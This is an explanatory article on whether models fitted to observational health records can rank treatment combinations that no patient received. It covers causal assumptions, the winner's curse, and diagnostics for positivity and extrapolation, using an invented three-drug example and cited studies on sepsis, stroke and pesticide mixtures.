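# Can a model fitted to observational health data rank combinations of care it never observed?

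## What does it mean to rank care combinations from health records?

Patients often receive several treatments at once. Someone in intensive care may get fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure within the same hour, and someone who has had a stroke may leave hospital with two or three prescriptions. A *combination* is a set of treatments or services that a patient receives together, including their doses where these matter. Ranking combinations means ordering them by how well a particular kind of patient would do under each.

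Randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, are the best source for such a ranking, but the number of combinations quickly outgrows the number of patients available. Three treatments that a doctor can each give or withhold make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) note in *From algorithms to action* that even a trial comparing two treatments would be infeasible if it had to cover every relevant subgroup of patients. Health records are more plentiful, but they are *observational data*, meaning that clinicians and patients chose the treatments rather than having them assigned at random. Researchers fit a statistical or machine-learning model to these records. The model takes a patient's characteristics and a combination of treatments and returns a score, such as a probability of survival. It returns a score for any combination the user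 enters, even one that no patient in the records received.

### Who wants such rankings

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is the main cause of death in hospitals, and its best treatment remains uncertain, according to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and must adjust both doses as the patient's condition changes. The paper's model, the AI Clinician, is intended for doctors at the bedside. It sorts patients into 750 groups by condition. For each group, it scores 25 combinations, each pairing one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, as described in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023).

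After a stroke, doctors must choose which drugs to prescribe to prevent another one. Antithrombotic drugs hinder clotting and come in two families, antiplatelets and anticoagulants; statins lower cholesterol. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) explains that guidelines leave doctors to decide for each patient when to start an anticoagulant after a large stroke that might bleed, how long to continue two antiplatelets together, and whether to add a statin outside its main indication. Rhee sorted the prescriptions of 44,894 Korean patients into six strategies. Two antiplatelets together accounted for 58.9% of them, an anticoagulant with a statin for 16.2%, an antiplatelet with a statin for 15.1%, conservative treatment for 5.6%, an anticoagulant alone for 2.5% and a single antiplatelet for 1.7%. Even in a registry this large, the rarest strategy has fewer than 800 patients,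 and dividing them by age or severity would leave still smaller groups.

Managers and insurers face the same problem with programmes of care that have several parts. A programme for a chronic illness might combine medication with coaching, reminders and outreach calls, and its planner wants to know which package to offer to whom. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) surveys models for this kind of engagement and for allocating appointments and staff. Earlier, *Causal Inference in Observational Data* (Yadav, 2016) used Mayo Clinic records to estimate the effects of sets of concurrent interventions. There is less research on these packages than on combinations of drugs. In *Individualised Treatment Effects Estimation with Composite Treatments and Composite Outcomes*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortage of work on "composite treatments"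 mainly to a shortage of data on all the treatments involved.

### Usual care and changed care

Most medical prediction models estimate risks that are no use for ranking combinations of care. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Its developers used data on people who were not on statins at the start and ignored whether they began taking them later. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction meets causal inference* that the result is the risk under the prescribing habits of the time, with some people on statins and some not. If statins work, this estimate is lower than the risk for someone who never takes one. A doctor who mistakes it for the untreated risk may withhold a statin from a patient who needs it.

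A model that predicts outcomes accurately can still lead to worse treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so a clinician decides not to give them palliative radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. These patients die sooner than similar patients did before the model was used, and the model still looks accurate because it predicted a poor outcome for them.

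Ranking care combinations requires *prediction under intervention*. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, define this as an estimate of what a person's risk would be if they followed a particular treatment strategy, given their individual characteristics. A model that includes the treatment as an input can predict risk with and without it, but the difference between the two predictions is an effect of the treatment only under causal assumptions. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* makes this point for outcome models in general.

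### Potential outcomes and the three conditions

Those assumptions are easiest to state with some notation. A *potential outcome*, written $Y^a$, is the outcome a patient would have under combination $a$, whether or not the patient received it. Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce the idea in *Causal Inference* with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed him depends on what would have happened without it, which no record contains. With three treatments, each given or not, every patient has eight potential outcomes, but only one is in the record.

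Effects on individuals are therefore generally out of reach, and analysts turn to averages over similar patients. Write $A$ for the combination a patient actually received, $Y$ for the recorded outcome and $L$ for the measured characteristics. The hope is that

$$E[Y^a \mid L=l] = E[Y \mid A=a,\, L=l].$$

The left side is the quantity a ranking requires: the average outcome if all patients with characteristics $l$ received $a$. The right side is the average outcome among those who did receive it, which can be computed from their records. The two sides are equal if three conditions all hold.

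*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of a patient who received $a$ is the potential outcome $Y^a$. This requires $a$ to name one well-defined treatment. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a paracetamol study in which some participants take one dose a week and others one a day. Combinations make this harder because each component has its own doses and timing. For example, each of the AI Clinician's 25 actions covers a range of doses. One patient's treatment must also not affect other patients' outcomes, a requirement that Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025) state alongside consistency in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*. This is usually a reasonable assumption for drugs, but less so for programmes that share staff because, as Zhao observes, an appointment or outreach call for one person can delay service for another.

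*Confounding* is the distortion that arises when something that influenced the choice of treatment also influences the outcome. Hernán and Robins illustrate it with twenty invented patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died (54%), and of the 7 who did not, 3 died (43%), so the transplant looks harmful. But doctors had favoured patients in critical condition. Two thirds of the critical patients died whether or not they received a transplant, and so did a quarter of the other patients. The apparent harm disappears once $L$ includes severity. *No unmeasured confounding* requires $L$ to contain enough such variables that, among patients with the same $L$, those who got $a$ would on average have fared like the others under $a$. Nobody can verify this from the records, because they don't show how patients who did not receive $a$ would have fared under it.

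*Positivity*, or overlap, is the condition that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment under comparison:

$$\Pr[A=a \mid L=l] > 0 \quad \text{for every } l \text{ that occurs among the patients.}$$

The probability in this formula is the *propensity*. If it is zero, because doctors rule the combination out or nobody has tried it, the right-hand side of the earlier equation is an average over no patients and is undefined. A *supported combination* for a patient is one that enough similar patients received. An analyst can sometimes use the data to check positivity, as Hernán and Robins note, but cannot check the condition on confounding this way.

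Of the 79 studies in the scoping review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 never mentioned positivity, and only seven mentioned or checked all three conditions. These omissions were more common in studies that used reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning used to build the AI Clinician.

### Policies and Q-functions

Reinforcement learning deals with repeated decisions whose effects appear later. The *state* is what the decision-maker knows about the patient at the time of a decision. The *action* is the treatment chosen, here a combination. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows. In Rhee's stroke study, the state contains 421 clinical features, the actions are the six drug strategies, and there are two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. The standard final reward is lower for greater disability at three months,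 with an extra deduction for death and a small bonus for near-full recovery. These weights are a choice, and different ones could change the ranking.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a treatment, or probabilities of treatments, to each patient state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the records, which in practice means whatever the clinicians did. The *target policy* is the one whose results we want to know, such as "always give the top-ranked combination".

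When decisions follow one another, the merit of a combination depends partly on what comes after it. The *Q-function* handles this. It is the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. In a form close to that of Ge and colleagues,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots \mid S_0=s,\ A_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\right],$$

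where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To rank the combinations for a patient in state $s$ is to sort them by $Q$. The AI Clinician's policy is simply to take the action with the largest estimated value in each state, on a scale on which Komorowski and colleagues let returns run from −100 to +100 and which stands for survival at 90 days.

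If there is only one decision and the reward is the outcome, the Q-function reduces to $E[Y^a \mid S=s]$, which is again the average potential outcome. The Q-function adds no information about untried combinations, and estimating it requires the same three conditions to hold at every step.

### An invented example with three treatments

Suppose a clinic has three treatments, A, B and C, for one illness, and each patient either recovers or does not. To rule out confounding, assume the clinic assigned combinations of treatments to patients at random. Assume also that every group was large enough that chance barely affected its recovery rate. The clinic used only seven of the eight possible combinations.

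| Combination | Patients who recovered |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 40% |
| A | 50% |
| B | 48% |
| C | 46% |
| A and B (AB) | 58% |
| A and C (AC) | 56% |
| B and C (BC) | 54% |
| A, B and C (ABC) | nobody received it |

Consistency holds by assumption, and the lottery removes confounding. Ranking the seven observed combinations requires no model. AB comes first, followed by AC, BC, A, B, C and no treatment. Positivity is the only assumption that fails, and it fails only for ABC, because every patient has zero probability of receiving it. The clinic wants to know whether ABC ranks above AB.

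### Getting the order right

Ranking the combinations is easier than estimating what share of patients would recover on ABC, because only the order has to be right. Suppose the true figure for ABC were 62%. A model that predicts 90% is off by 28 points but still correctly ranks ABC first. A model that predicts 57% is off by only 5 points but ranks AB first, so patients given its top choice would recover at 58% instead of 62%.

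Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, build a general argument on this. They would judge a model by its *regret*, the average gap between the outcome under the best action and the outcome under the action the model picks:

$$\text{Regret} = E\left[Y^{a^*} - Y^{\hat a}\right],$$

with $a^*$ the best action for each patient and $\hat a$ the model's choice. The first model above has a regret of zero and the second a regret of four points. It follows that even confounded data can support good decisions, as long as the bias does not push an option across the line that separates it from its rivals. Their evidence comes from advertising. Using data on almost 14 million users, whom an advertising platform had targeted at random, they trained one model to estimate the effect of an ad and another merely to predict who would buy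 without seeing one. Targeting by the second, which had no data on people who saw the ad, brought in at least as many purchases.

This is the strongest argument for ranking from imperfect records. But the choice there was between two options, showing an ad or not, and both had been tried on very large numbers of people. Fernández-Loría and Provost could check the ranking against random assignments they had held back. ABC can't be checked this way because there are no data on it to hold back.

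People who use a ranking also act on its top entry, so a mistake there does far more harm than one further down. Suppose that ABC actually cures only 45%, perhaps because the third drug interferes with the other two, and that a model scores it somewhere above 58%. The model still puts 22 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight combinations in the right order, but every patient treated according to its ranking gets ABC, which is 13 points worse than AB and worse than any of the three drugs alone. An error of the same size in the other direction would have put ABC last and harmed no one.

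Sorting a list by score is enough to move overestimates to the top. Recorded recoveries keep the score for AB near 58%, but no recorded outcomes constrain the score for ABC. Zhao warns that learned policies may likewise recommend rare actions where the data offer the least support.

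## Why do the data not settle the effect of a combination nobody received?

In the invented clinic's seven recovery rates, A adds 10 points, B adds 8 and C adds 6, and each pair adds the sum of its parts. If ABC also does, its rate is 40 + 10 + 8 + 6 = 64%, six points higher than AB's. But another pattern fits the same seven rates just as well and gives ABC 44%.

### Two models, one set of records

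Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if a patient receives the treatment in question and 0 if not. Both predictions come from one formula:

$$\text{recovery rate (\%)} = 40 + 10a + 8b + 6c + \theta\,abc.$$

The last term is an *interaction*, the difference between a combination's effect and the sum of its components' effects. The product $abc$ is 1 for a patient who receives all three treatments and 0 for everyone else, so $\theta$ does not affect the model's rates for the seven observed groups. Setting $\theta$ to 0 gives the additive model, which predicts a rate of 64% for ABC, while setting it to −20 lowers the prediction to 44%. Both models reproduce the table exactly, as does a model with any other value of $\theta$ that keeps the rate for ABC between 0 and 100%.

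ABC ranks first if $64 + \theta$ is more than 58, that is, if $\theta$ is above −6. The records contain no information about whether it is. A million more patients on the same seven combinations would make the estimates of the 40, the 10, the 8 and the 6 more precise but leave $\theta$ as uncertain as before. Holding out patients, the standard check on a predictive model, does not help either. The analyst fits the model to some patients and tests it on others, but the held-out patients come from the same seven groups, where the two models make identical predictions and therefore identical errors. Assigning a hundred patients to ABC at random would be enough to tell 64% from 44%, since the standard error of their recovery rate would be about 5 points.

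Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The recovery rate under ABC is not identified because positivity fails for ABC.

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* has an even smaller example. Every patient starts with a score of 0 or 1, treatment would raise it by 1, and nobody in the records is treated. A formula that predicts the starting score for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones is right about every patient on record. But if everyone were treated, the true scores would be 1 and 2, so the formula's prediction of 0 would be wrong for every patient.

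More flexible methods also fill the gap, each with its own default. A regression with no term for $abc$ sets $\theta$ to 0, and so does one that includes the term but penalises large coefficients, because shrinking $\theta$ does not worsen the fit. A decision tree that splits patients by A and then by B puts ABC in the same branch as AB, so it predicts 58% for both. Averaging the three most similar combinations, AB, AC and BC, gives 56%, which puts ABC behind AB. The choice of method therefore determines what the next patient gets, even though it involves no medical judgement about ABC.

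### Missing combinations, missing patients and missing orders

Health records can lack a combination even when each of its components is common. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, study this problem in pesticide mixtures. Among the women in their Californian data, exposures to five of seven pesticide classes rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. Lowering one exposure while leaving the others alone can therefore produce a mixture that few or none of the women encountered. Similarly, if doctors raise the doses of two drugs together as patients get sicker, the records will include many patients on high doses of both but hardly any on a high dose of one and a low dose of the other.

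Sometimes the records include the combination, but not for patients like the one being treated. Suppose the clinic had given ABC only to patients under 60, of whom 62% recovered, and the next patient is 75. Predicting this patient's chance of recovery on ABC requires an extra term for being 60 or over and on ABC. That term is zero for everyone in the records, just as $\theta\,abc$ was. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) gives an example from the treatment of children with HIV. Patients who break a drug down quickly have low concentrations of it on standard doses. They would need doses that doctors rarely prescribe to reach a high concentration, so a prediction for them at high concentrations depends largely on data from other patients.

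Even when the data include a combination, they may not include every order in which its treatments can be given. If the clinic always started with A and added B a month later, its 58% for AB would describe only that sequence. Ten treatments can be given in more than 3.6 million orders, so even huge databases have few or no patients for many of them. In *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network*, Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues (2016) searched 250 million patient records from four countries for people newly diagnosed with one of three conditions and traced their prescriptions over three years. They found that 24% of those with high blood pressure, 11% of those with depression and 10% of those with diabetes had a drug sequence that no other patient in the data shared.

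A unique sequence of treatments does not by itself rule out a prediction. If what happens next depends only on a patient's present state, an analyst can pool patients who reached that state by different routes. Reinforcement-learning models usually assume that only the present state matters. Even then, positivity must hold at every decision point, as *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) points out, so a single step that no doctor ever took leaves the whole plan unsupported.

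### Contraindications and small numbers

*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) defines positivity as failing when some group of patients rarely or never receives a treatment. The difference between "rarely" and "never" matters a good deal.

A *structural* failure means that certain kinds of patients cannot receive the treatment. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of people who reach hospital more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs. A contraindication to one drug rules out every combination that contains it. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) considers adding an NSAID, an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, to an opioid.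 Doctors avoid NSAIDs in patients with heart failure. If they never prescribe them to these patients, no opioid user with heart failure can follow the add-on plan.

A *practical* failure occurs when patients of this kind could have received the treatment but too few did. The effect is identified in principle but hard to estimate.

The records may not show which kind of failure has occurred. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) construct a sample of 246 people in which one subgroup has 15 members, all treated. Perhaps nobody in that subgroup can go untreated, or perhaps each member had a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case all 15 would be treated 86% of the time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowledge of the illness and of prescribing rules.

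Collecting more records can help only with practical failure, and it doesn't always help then. With a continuous characteristic such as body mass index, exact matches run out however large the sample, so the analyst needs a model that uses data from patients with similar values. The model adds information from outside the data, and that information has to be correct. Zivich and colleagues estimated propensities in their sample with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. When they required at least ten people in each final branch, the estimates were close to those of a simple regression. When they required only five, the forest could estimate the chance of going untreated as exactly zero for the subgroup of 15, which makes any calculation that divides by this chance impossible. The forest therefore still relied on an assumption, made through the choice of minimum branch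 size.

When the failure is structural, the combination may not belong in the ranking at all. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in thinking about a patient's outcome under a treatment that the patient could never receive. It is sensible to leave a contraindicated drug off the list. ABC is a harder case because nothing in the example forbids it, but somebody decided to leave it out of the clinic's lottery. If that person had heard of bad reactions, the empty row suggests that $\theta$ is well below zero, and a model fitted to the other seven rows cannot use that information.

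### More characteristics, fewer comparable patients

In real records doctors choose the treatments, so confounding is a problem again, and the usual way to remove it makes positivity harder to satisfy. Suppose doctors gave ABC mainly to patients with mild illness. An analyst can remove the confounding by adjusting for severity, as with the heart transplants, but positivity then requires severely ill patients who received ABC, and there are hardly any. If doctors gave ABC only to patients with mild illness, there are none, and positivity fails once the analyst adjusts for severity.

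D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how severe this conflict becomes as the number of recorded characteristics grows. They compare two treatments and assume *strict overlap*, meaning that every patient's propensity lies between some small number $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, every patient has at least a 10% chance of either treatment. It follows that no method, however clever, can guess from the characteristics which treatment a patient received and be right more than 90% of the time. The two treatment groups must also resemble each other. If they are equally large and the $p$ characteristics are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, the result of D'Amour and colleagues becomes

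$$\text{average difference between group means} \le \frac{2.67}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

With ten characteristics, the groups may differ by up to 0.84 standard deviations on average, but with 421, the number in Rhee's stroke records, the limit falls to 0.13. Clinical measurements are usually correlated, which loosens the bound, so 0.13 is too strict for real patients. But when doctors choose treatments based on the patient's characteristics, the groups tend to differ in many respects at once.

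A simple count leads to the same conclusion. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of patient. Fewer than 800 of Rhee's patients received the rarest drug strategy, so if every kind occurred, more than 200 kinds would include no one who received it.

Analysts often respond by *trimming*, which means dropping the patients whose treatment was nearly certain. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove most of the patients. If the recorded characteristics correctly predict the treatment of 95% of patients, at most half of all patients can have propensities between 10% and 90%. If they predict it for 99%, at most a tenth can. The remaining patients may also differ from those the ranking was meant for.

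A model can safely leave out some characteristics. For example, which doctor was on duty may affect the choice of drug but have no other bearing on the outcome. Including it then reduces overlap without removing any confounding, and D'Amour and colleagues repeat the advice to exclude such variables. Severity has to be included even if it reduces overlap, because it affects both the choice of drug and the outcome.

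### Why errors rise to the top

Sorting combinations by score inflates the top entry. Suppose 20 combinations all have a true recovery rate of 50%, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, with independent, normally distributed errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 20 will be about 19 points too high on average, at 69%, because the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87. The excess is about 6 points with two combinations and about 20 with 25, the number the AI Clinician compares.

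This is the *winner's curse*, named after auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most. It also appears in real data. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) examined ways of asking donors for money and found that conventional estimates for the best performers were substantially too high. After correction, there was no longer enough evidence that the second-best approach, asking for 25% more than a donor's largest past gift, worked at all.

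*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes inflation of the winner's score from regret, because an inflated score does not always mean a bad choice. Among 20 equally good combinations, every choice has zero regret. Patients are worse off when inferior treatments have much less precise estimates than the others. Suppose that 19 of the combinations have a standard error of 2 points and one, which few patients received, has a standard error of 20. If all 20 are equally good, the rare one will score highest about 43% of the time. If its true rate is 10 points lower than the others', it will still score highest about a quarter of the time.

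School rankings have the same problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites research that found six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the state's smallest 3%, four times their proportional share. Units with little data are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings, but a clinic that follows a ranking acts on the options at the top.

The standard error may give no warning that the estimate for ABC is wrong. It measures only chance variation, assuming the model is right, and the clinic's groups are so large that the additive model's 64% would have a standard error close to zero. A common remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the best option with one half of the data and estimate its value with the other half, where the chance errors that favored it do not recur. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that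 this fails if the model itself is biased, since the bias is present in both halves. If the true $\theta$ is −20, the additive model will overrate ABC by 20 points in each half of the clinic's records, so the two estimates will agree even though both are wrong.

### Doesn't every prediction extrapolate?

One could argue that ABC is just a more ambitious case of what medicine does every day, since all prediction goes beyond the data. No two patients are identical, and a doctor who treats a 55-year-old based on evidence from people aged 54 and 56 is also relying on an assumption.

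The objection is correct that both predictions need an assumption, but the one about age is better supported. For the 55-year-old, the doctor assumes that outcomes change gradually with age. Much medical experience supports this, and data from both younger and older patients limit the error. ABC has patients on one side only. If the eight combinations are the corners of a cube, AB, AC and BC are next to ABC, but no weighted average of the seven observed corners gives the position of the eighth.

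So the support has to come from outside the records, for instance from laboratory work on how the drugs act or a trial of ABC in a related illness. Such evidence might justify assuming additivity, or assuming that a treatment has the same effect on everyone. D'Amour and colleagues note that the second assumption would let an analyst apply an effect estimated in patients with overlap to patients without it. But in van Amsterdam's example, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming equal effects. Koo and colleagues assume only a limit on how sharply outcomes can change with exposure, so they get a range of answers rather than a single one.

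Knowledge of how drugs act can also mislead. Diuretics, NSAIDs and a family of blood-pressure drugs that includes ACE inhibitors each disturb the kidney's blood supply in a different way, so doctors have long warned against the "triple whammy" of taking all three. A study of 487,372 people on blood-pressure drugs seemed to confirm the danger. I.M. Matters (2013) reported that adding an NSAID to one of the other two types was not associated with more acute kidney injury, but taking all three was associated with a 31% higher rate (95% confidence interval 12% to 53%). Records of the pairs alone would not have shown this increase.

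More recent evidence conflicts with this. Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, studied 92,880 Japanese patients and compared periods on and off the drugs within the same person, which removes confounding by traits that stay constant. They found the three drugs together no riskier than a diuretic with an NSAID (rate ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.19). When they followed patients only up to their first kidney injury, the three drugs appeared less than half as risky as those two. Researchers still disagree about how the third drug changes the risk, even though thousands of recorded patients have taken the combination.

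To rank the combinations, the clinic needs good grounds for believing that $\theta$ is above −6, but it doesn't need to know that $\theta$ is zero. If the clinic could infer from pharmacology and earlier trials that $\theta$ is between −5 and +5, it could rank ABC first without knowing whether 59% or 69% of patients would recover.

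## How can one tell that a combination lies outside the data?

In the invented clinic, the empty row for ABC in the table shows that no patient received that combination. Real records contain more treatments and more kinds of patient, so gaps are harder to see. Simple counts reveal some of them, but dividing the records this finely soon leaves too few patients in each group. Other checks need fewer patients because they use a model of which patients receive which treatments, but that model can be wrong.

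### Counting patients

The crudest check is to count the patients who received each combination. If 50,000 patients were spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no treatments, each combination would have about 49. If about half of those 49 recover, the standard error of the recovery rate is about 7 percentage points. Measuring the difference in recovery rate between two combinations with a standard error of 2 points takes about 1,250 patients on each. The minimum count therefore depends on how small a difference would change the ranking.

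Real prescribing is far less even. If each of the ten drugs went to 10% of patients, independently of the others, about 17,400 of the 50,000 patients would take none of them, and any particular three-drug combination would have about 24 patients. Only about 80 patients would take five or more drugs, but 638 of the 1,024 combinations contain that many, so more than half of all combinations would have no patients. Doctors also tend to prescribe some drugs together and keep others apart, which makes the counts even more uneven.

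An overall count can hide a gap in one group of patients, so the next step is to count within groups. If the 50,000 patients fall into 20 equal groups, each combination has an average of about 2.4 patients per group. Even if every combination were equally likely, chance would leave about 9% of the combinations in each group with no patients. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives the example of a programme that some hospitals use and others do not. If only tertiary (specialist referral) hospitals use it, a table split by hospital type has an obvious empty cell. A regression that adjusts for hospital type would still return an estimate, with no sign of the gap.

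An empty cell may be due to chance, like the lack of untreated patients in the subgroup of 15 described earlier. A filled cell can also mislead. If the group is "60 and over" and everyone in it who received ABC was under 65, a 75-year-old passes the check even though no comparable patient received ABC.

### Estimating propensities

Analysts can fit a model that uses all the characteristics at once to predict which combination a patient received, which avoids dividing patients into groups. The predicted probabilities are estimated propensities. A patient counts as supported if the estimated propensity of every treatment under comparison exceeds a threshold. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) mention 0.1 as a rule of thumb in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*.

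That rule suits a comparison of two treatments but not a long list of combinations. A patient's propensities add up to 1, so no more than ten of the 1,024 combinations can reach 10%. In Rhee's stroke registry, 1.7% of patients received the rarest of the six drug strategies, so at most 17% of patients could have had a propensity of at least 10% for it. The expected number of comparable recipients is a better guide, because a propensity of 1% means about 500 recipients among 50,000 similar patients but only three among 300.

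To evaluate a policy, Oberst and colleagues require an adequate propensity only for the treatments that the policy might assign to a given patient. A clinic choosing between AB and ABC can therefore ignore the other six combinations when checking for support.

Comparing two combinations requires support for both, and some software makes this easy to overlook. causallib's *Positivity filtering*, a guide to a Python library, assumes that each patient received one treatment, so an analyst would have to code ABC as a single treatment. The library can then check one treatment against another or against all the rest together. In its simulated example with 500 patients and five treatments, 88% of patients pass when treatment 1 is checked against the rest, but only 76% pass when it is checked against treatment 5. Some patients evidently have counterparts on one of the other treatments but not on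 the specific treatment being compared. Checking every pair among 1,024 combinations would take 523,776 comparisons.

Propensities also cannot show whether the records contain a given kind of patient, because they only describe how doctors choose among treatments for such patients. A propensity model fitted to adults may return 50% for a child. Oberst and colleagues demonstrate the problem with measurements of iris flowers. They looked for the region where two species overlap and withheld a third species from the data. A method that draws the largest box free of extreme propensities put several flowers of the third species inside the overlap region, even though it had no data on flowers like them.

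The probability of any exact dose is zero, so the check uses a density, which measures how concentrated the recorded doses are around that dose. Bao and Schomaker estimate the density for patients with given characteristics and find the most densely populated range that contains, say, 95% of their doses. A dose outside this range counts as unsupported. Their *non-overlap ratio* is the share of all patients for whom a given dose is unsupported. In 83 children taking the HIV drug efavirenz, the ratio was low for blood concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L and rose on either side. The analyst chooses the percentage, and Bao and Schomaker also tried 90% and 99%. The percentage doesn't account for sample size, because the range covers 95% of doses whether the estimate comes from 83 children or 83,000. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*,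 propose a related check that shows for each patient how well the data can support the estimate an analyst wants.

### Measuring distance

Two further checks come from political science, where researchers ask questions such as what would have happened if Saudi Arabia had become a full democracy in 1996. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, start from a simple inequality. Take two models, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that agree where data are plentiful, and suppose their predictions change by at most $L_1$ and $L_2$ per unit of distance. At a point $x$ outside that region,

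$$|g_1(x)-g_2(x)| \le (L_1+L_2)\times(\text{distance from } x \text{ to the data}).$$

The further a combination lies from the data, the more two models that fit the data equally well can disagree about it, because the data constrain their predictions less.

King and Zeng measure the distance between two cases by taking their difference on each characteristic, dividing it by the range of that characteristic in the data, and averaging the results. Suppose the clinic's data cover an age range of 60 years, severity scores from 0 to 10, and both sexes. The 75-year-old's nearest counterpart on ABC is 60, has a severity score 2 points lower and is of the same sex. The distance is (15/60 + 2/10 + 0)/3 = 0.15, which means the two patients differ by an average of 15% of each characteristic's range. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a case as near if it is closer than roughly the average distance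 between pairs of cases in the data. That average was about 0.1 in their data on governments, where each record covers one country in one year. Almost no records were that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia, but about a quarter were that close to a Hungary that had become fully democratic in 1989.

For combinations, the distance should be measured only to patients who received the combination in question. If treatments are averaged in with the other characteristics, a patient on AB looks very close to an otherwise identical patient on ABC, because they differ by only one item. The average also gives every characteristic the same weight. With Rhee's 421 features, two patients who differ only in whether they have kidney failure are 1/421, or about 0.002, apart, which is far too close if the drug is dangerous for failing kidneys.

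### The convex hull test

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. On paper, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A new case $x$ lies inside it if some weighted average of the recorded cases $x_i$ equals $x$:

$$x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

King and Zeng treat predictions inside the hull as interpolation and those outside it as extrapolation. The test needs no threshold because the answer is yes or no. Computing the hull is impractical with more than eight or nine variables, so they use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to search directly for suitable weights. The search takes seconds.

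The test correctly places ABC outside the clinic's data because no weighted average of the seven observed combinations equals it, just as no corner of the cube is a weighted average of the other corners.

The test can miss an important gap when the variables are doses. Suppose some patients took 10 mg of one drug, others took 10 mg of a second drug, and nobody took both. The combination of 5 mg of each is halfway between these two groups, so it lies inside the hull, although the records contain no information on how the drugs interact. Adding the product of the two doses as another variable exposes the gap, since the product is 25 for the new combination and 0 for every recorded patient. King and Zeng recommend adding such terms only if the analyst knows they affect the outcome, because otherwise they can cause false alarms.

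The test can also be too strict. If all the characteristics are yes-or-no items, every patient whose exact profile is new lies outside the hull, and with hundreds of items nearly every new patient has a new profile. Most cases can fail even with a handful of variables. King and Zeng took 5,814 yearly records of countries from a well-studied field and switched each full democracy to autocracy and each autocracy to full democracy. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases fell inside the hull.

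Critics responded with measures that rely on further assumptions about how the data arise. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are true, but point out that researchers are usually unsure whether they hold. The additive model's 64% for ABC could likewise be right even though ABC is outside the hull.

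Koo and colleagues applied the hull test to the pesticide mixtures described earlier, using seven exposures and the mother's age within each education group. When they lowered all seven exposures together by up to 20%, at least 97% of the 259 women stayed inside the hull. When they lowered only the neonicotinoids, a quarter of the women were outside after a 5% reduction and nearly half after a 20% reduction.

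### Rules a doctor can read

A propensity or a distance flags a patient but doesn't describe the region where data are lacking. Oberst and colleagues' OverRule method describes the supported region in short rules about age, diagnoses and procedures. It first looks for the smallest region that contains nearly all the patients, by finding rules that separate real patients from artificial ones with randomly generated characteristics. This step excludes regions with almost no patients, where propensity estimates can be unreliable. Within the remaining region, OverRule labels patients by whether their estimated propensities exceed the threshold and fits a second set of rules to the labels. A patient counts as supported only if they satisfy both sets of rules.

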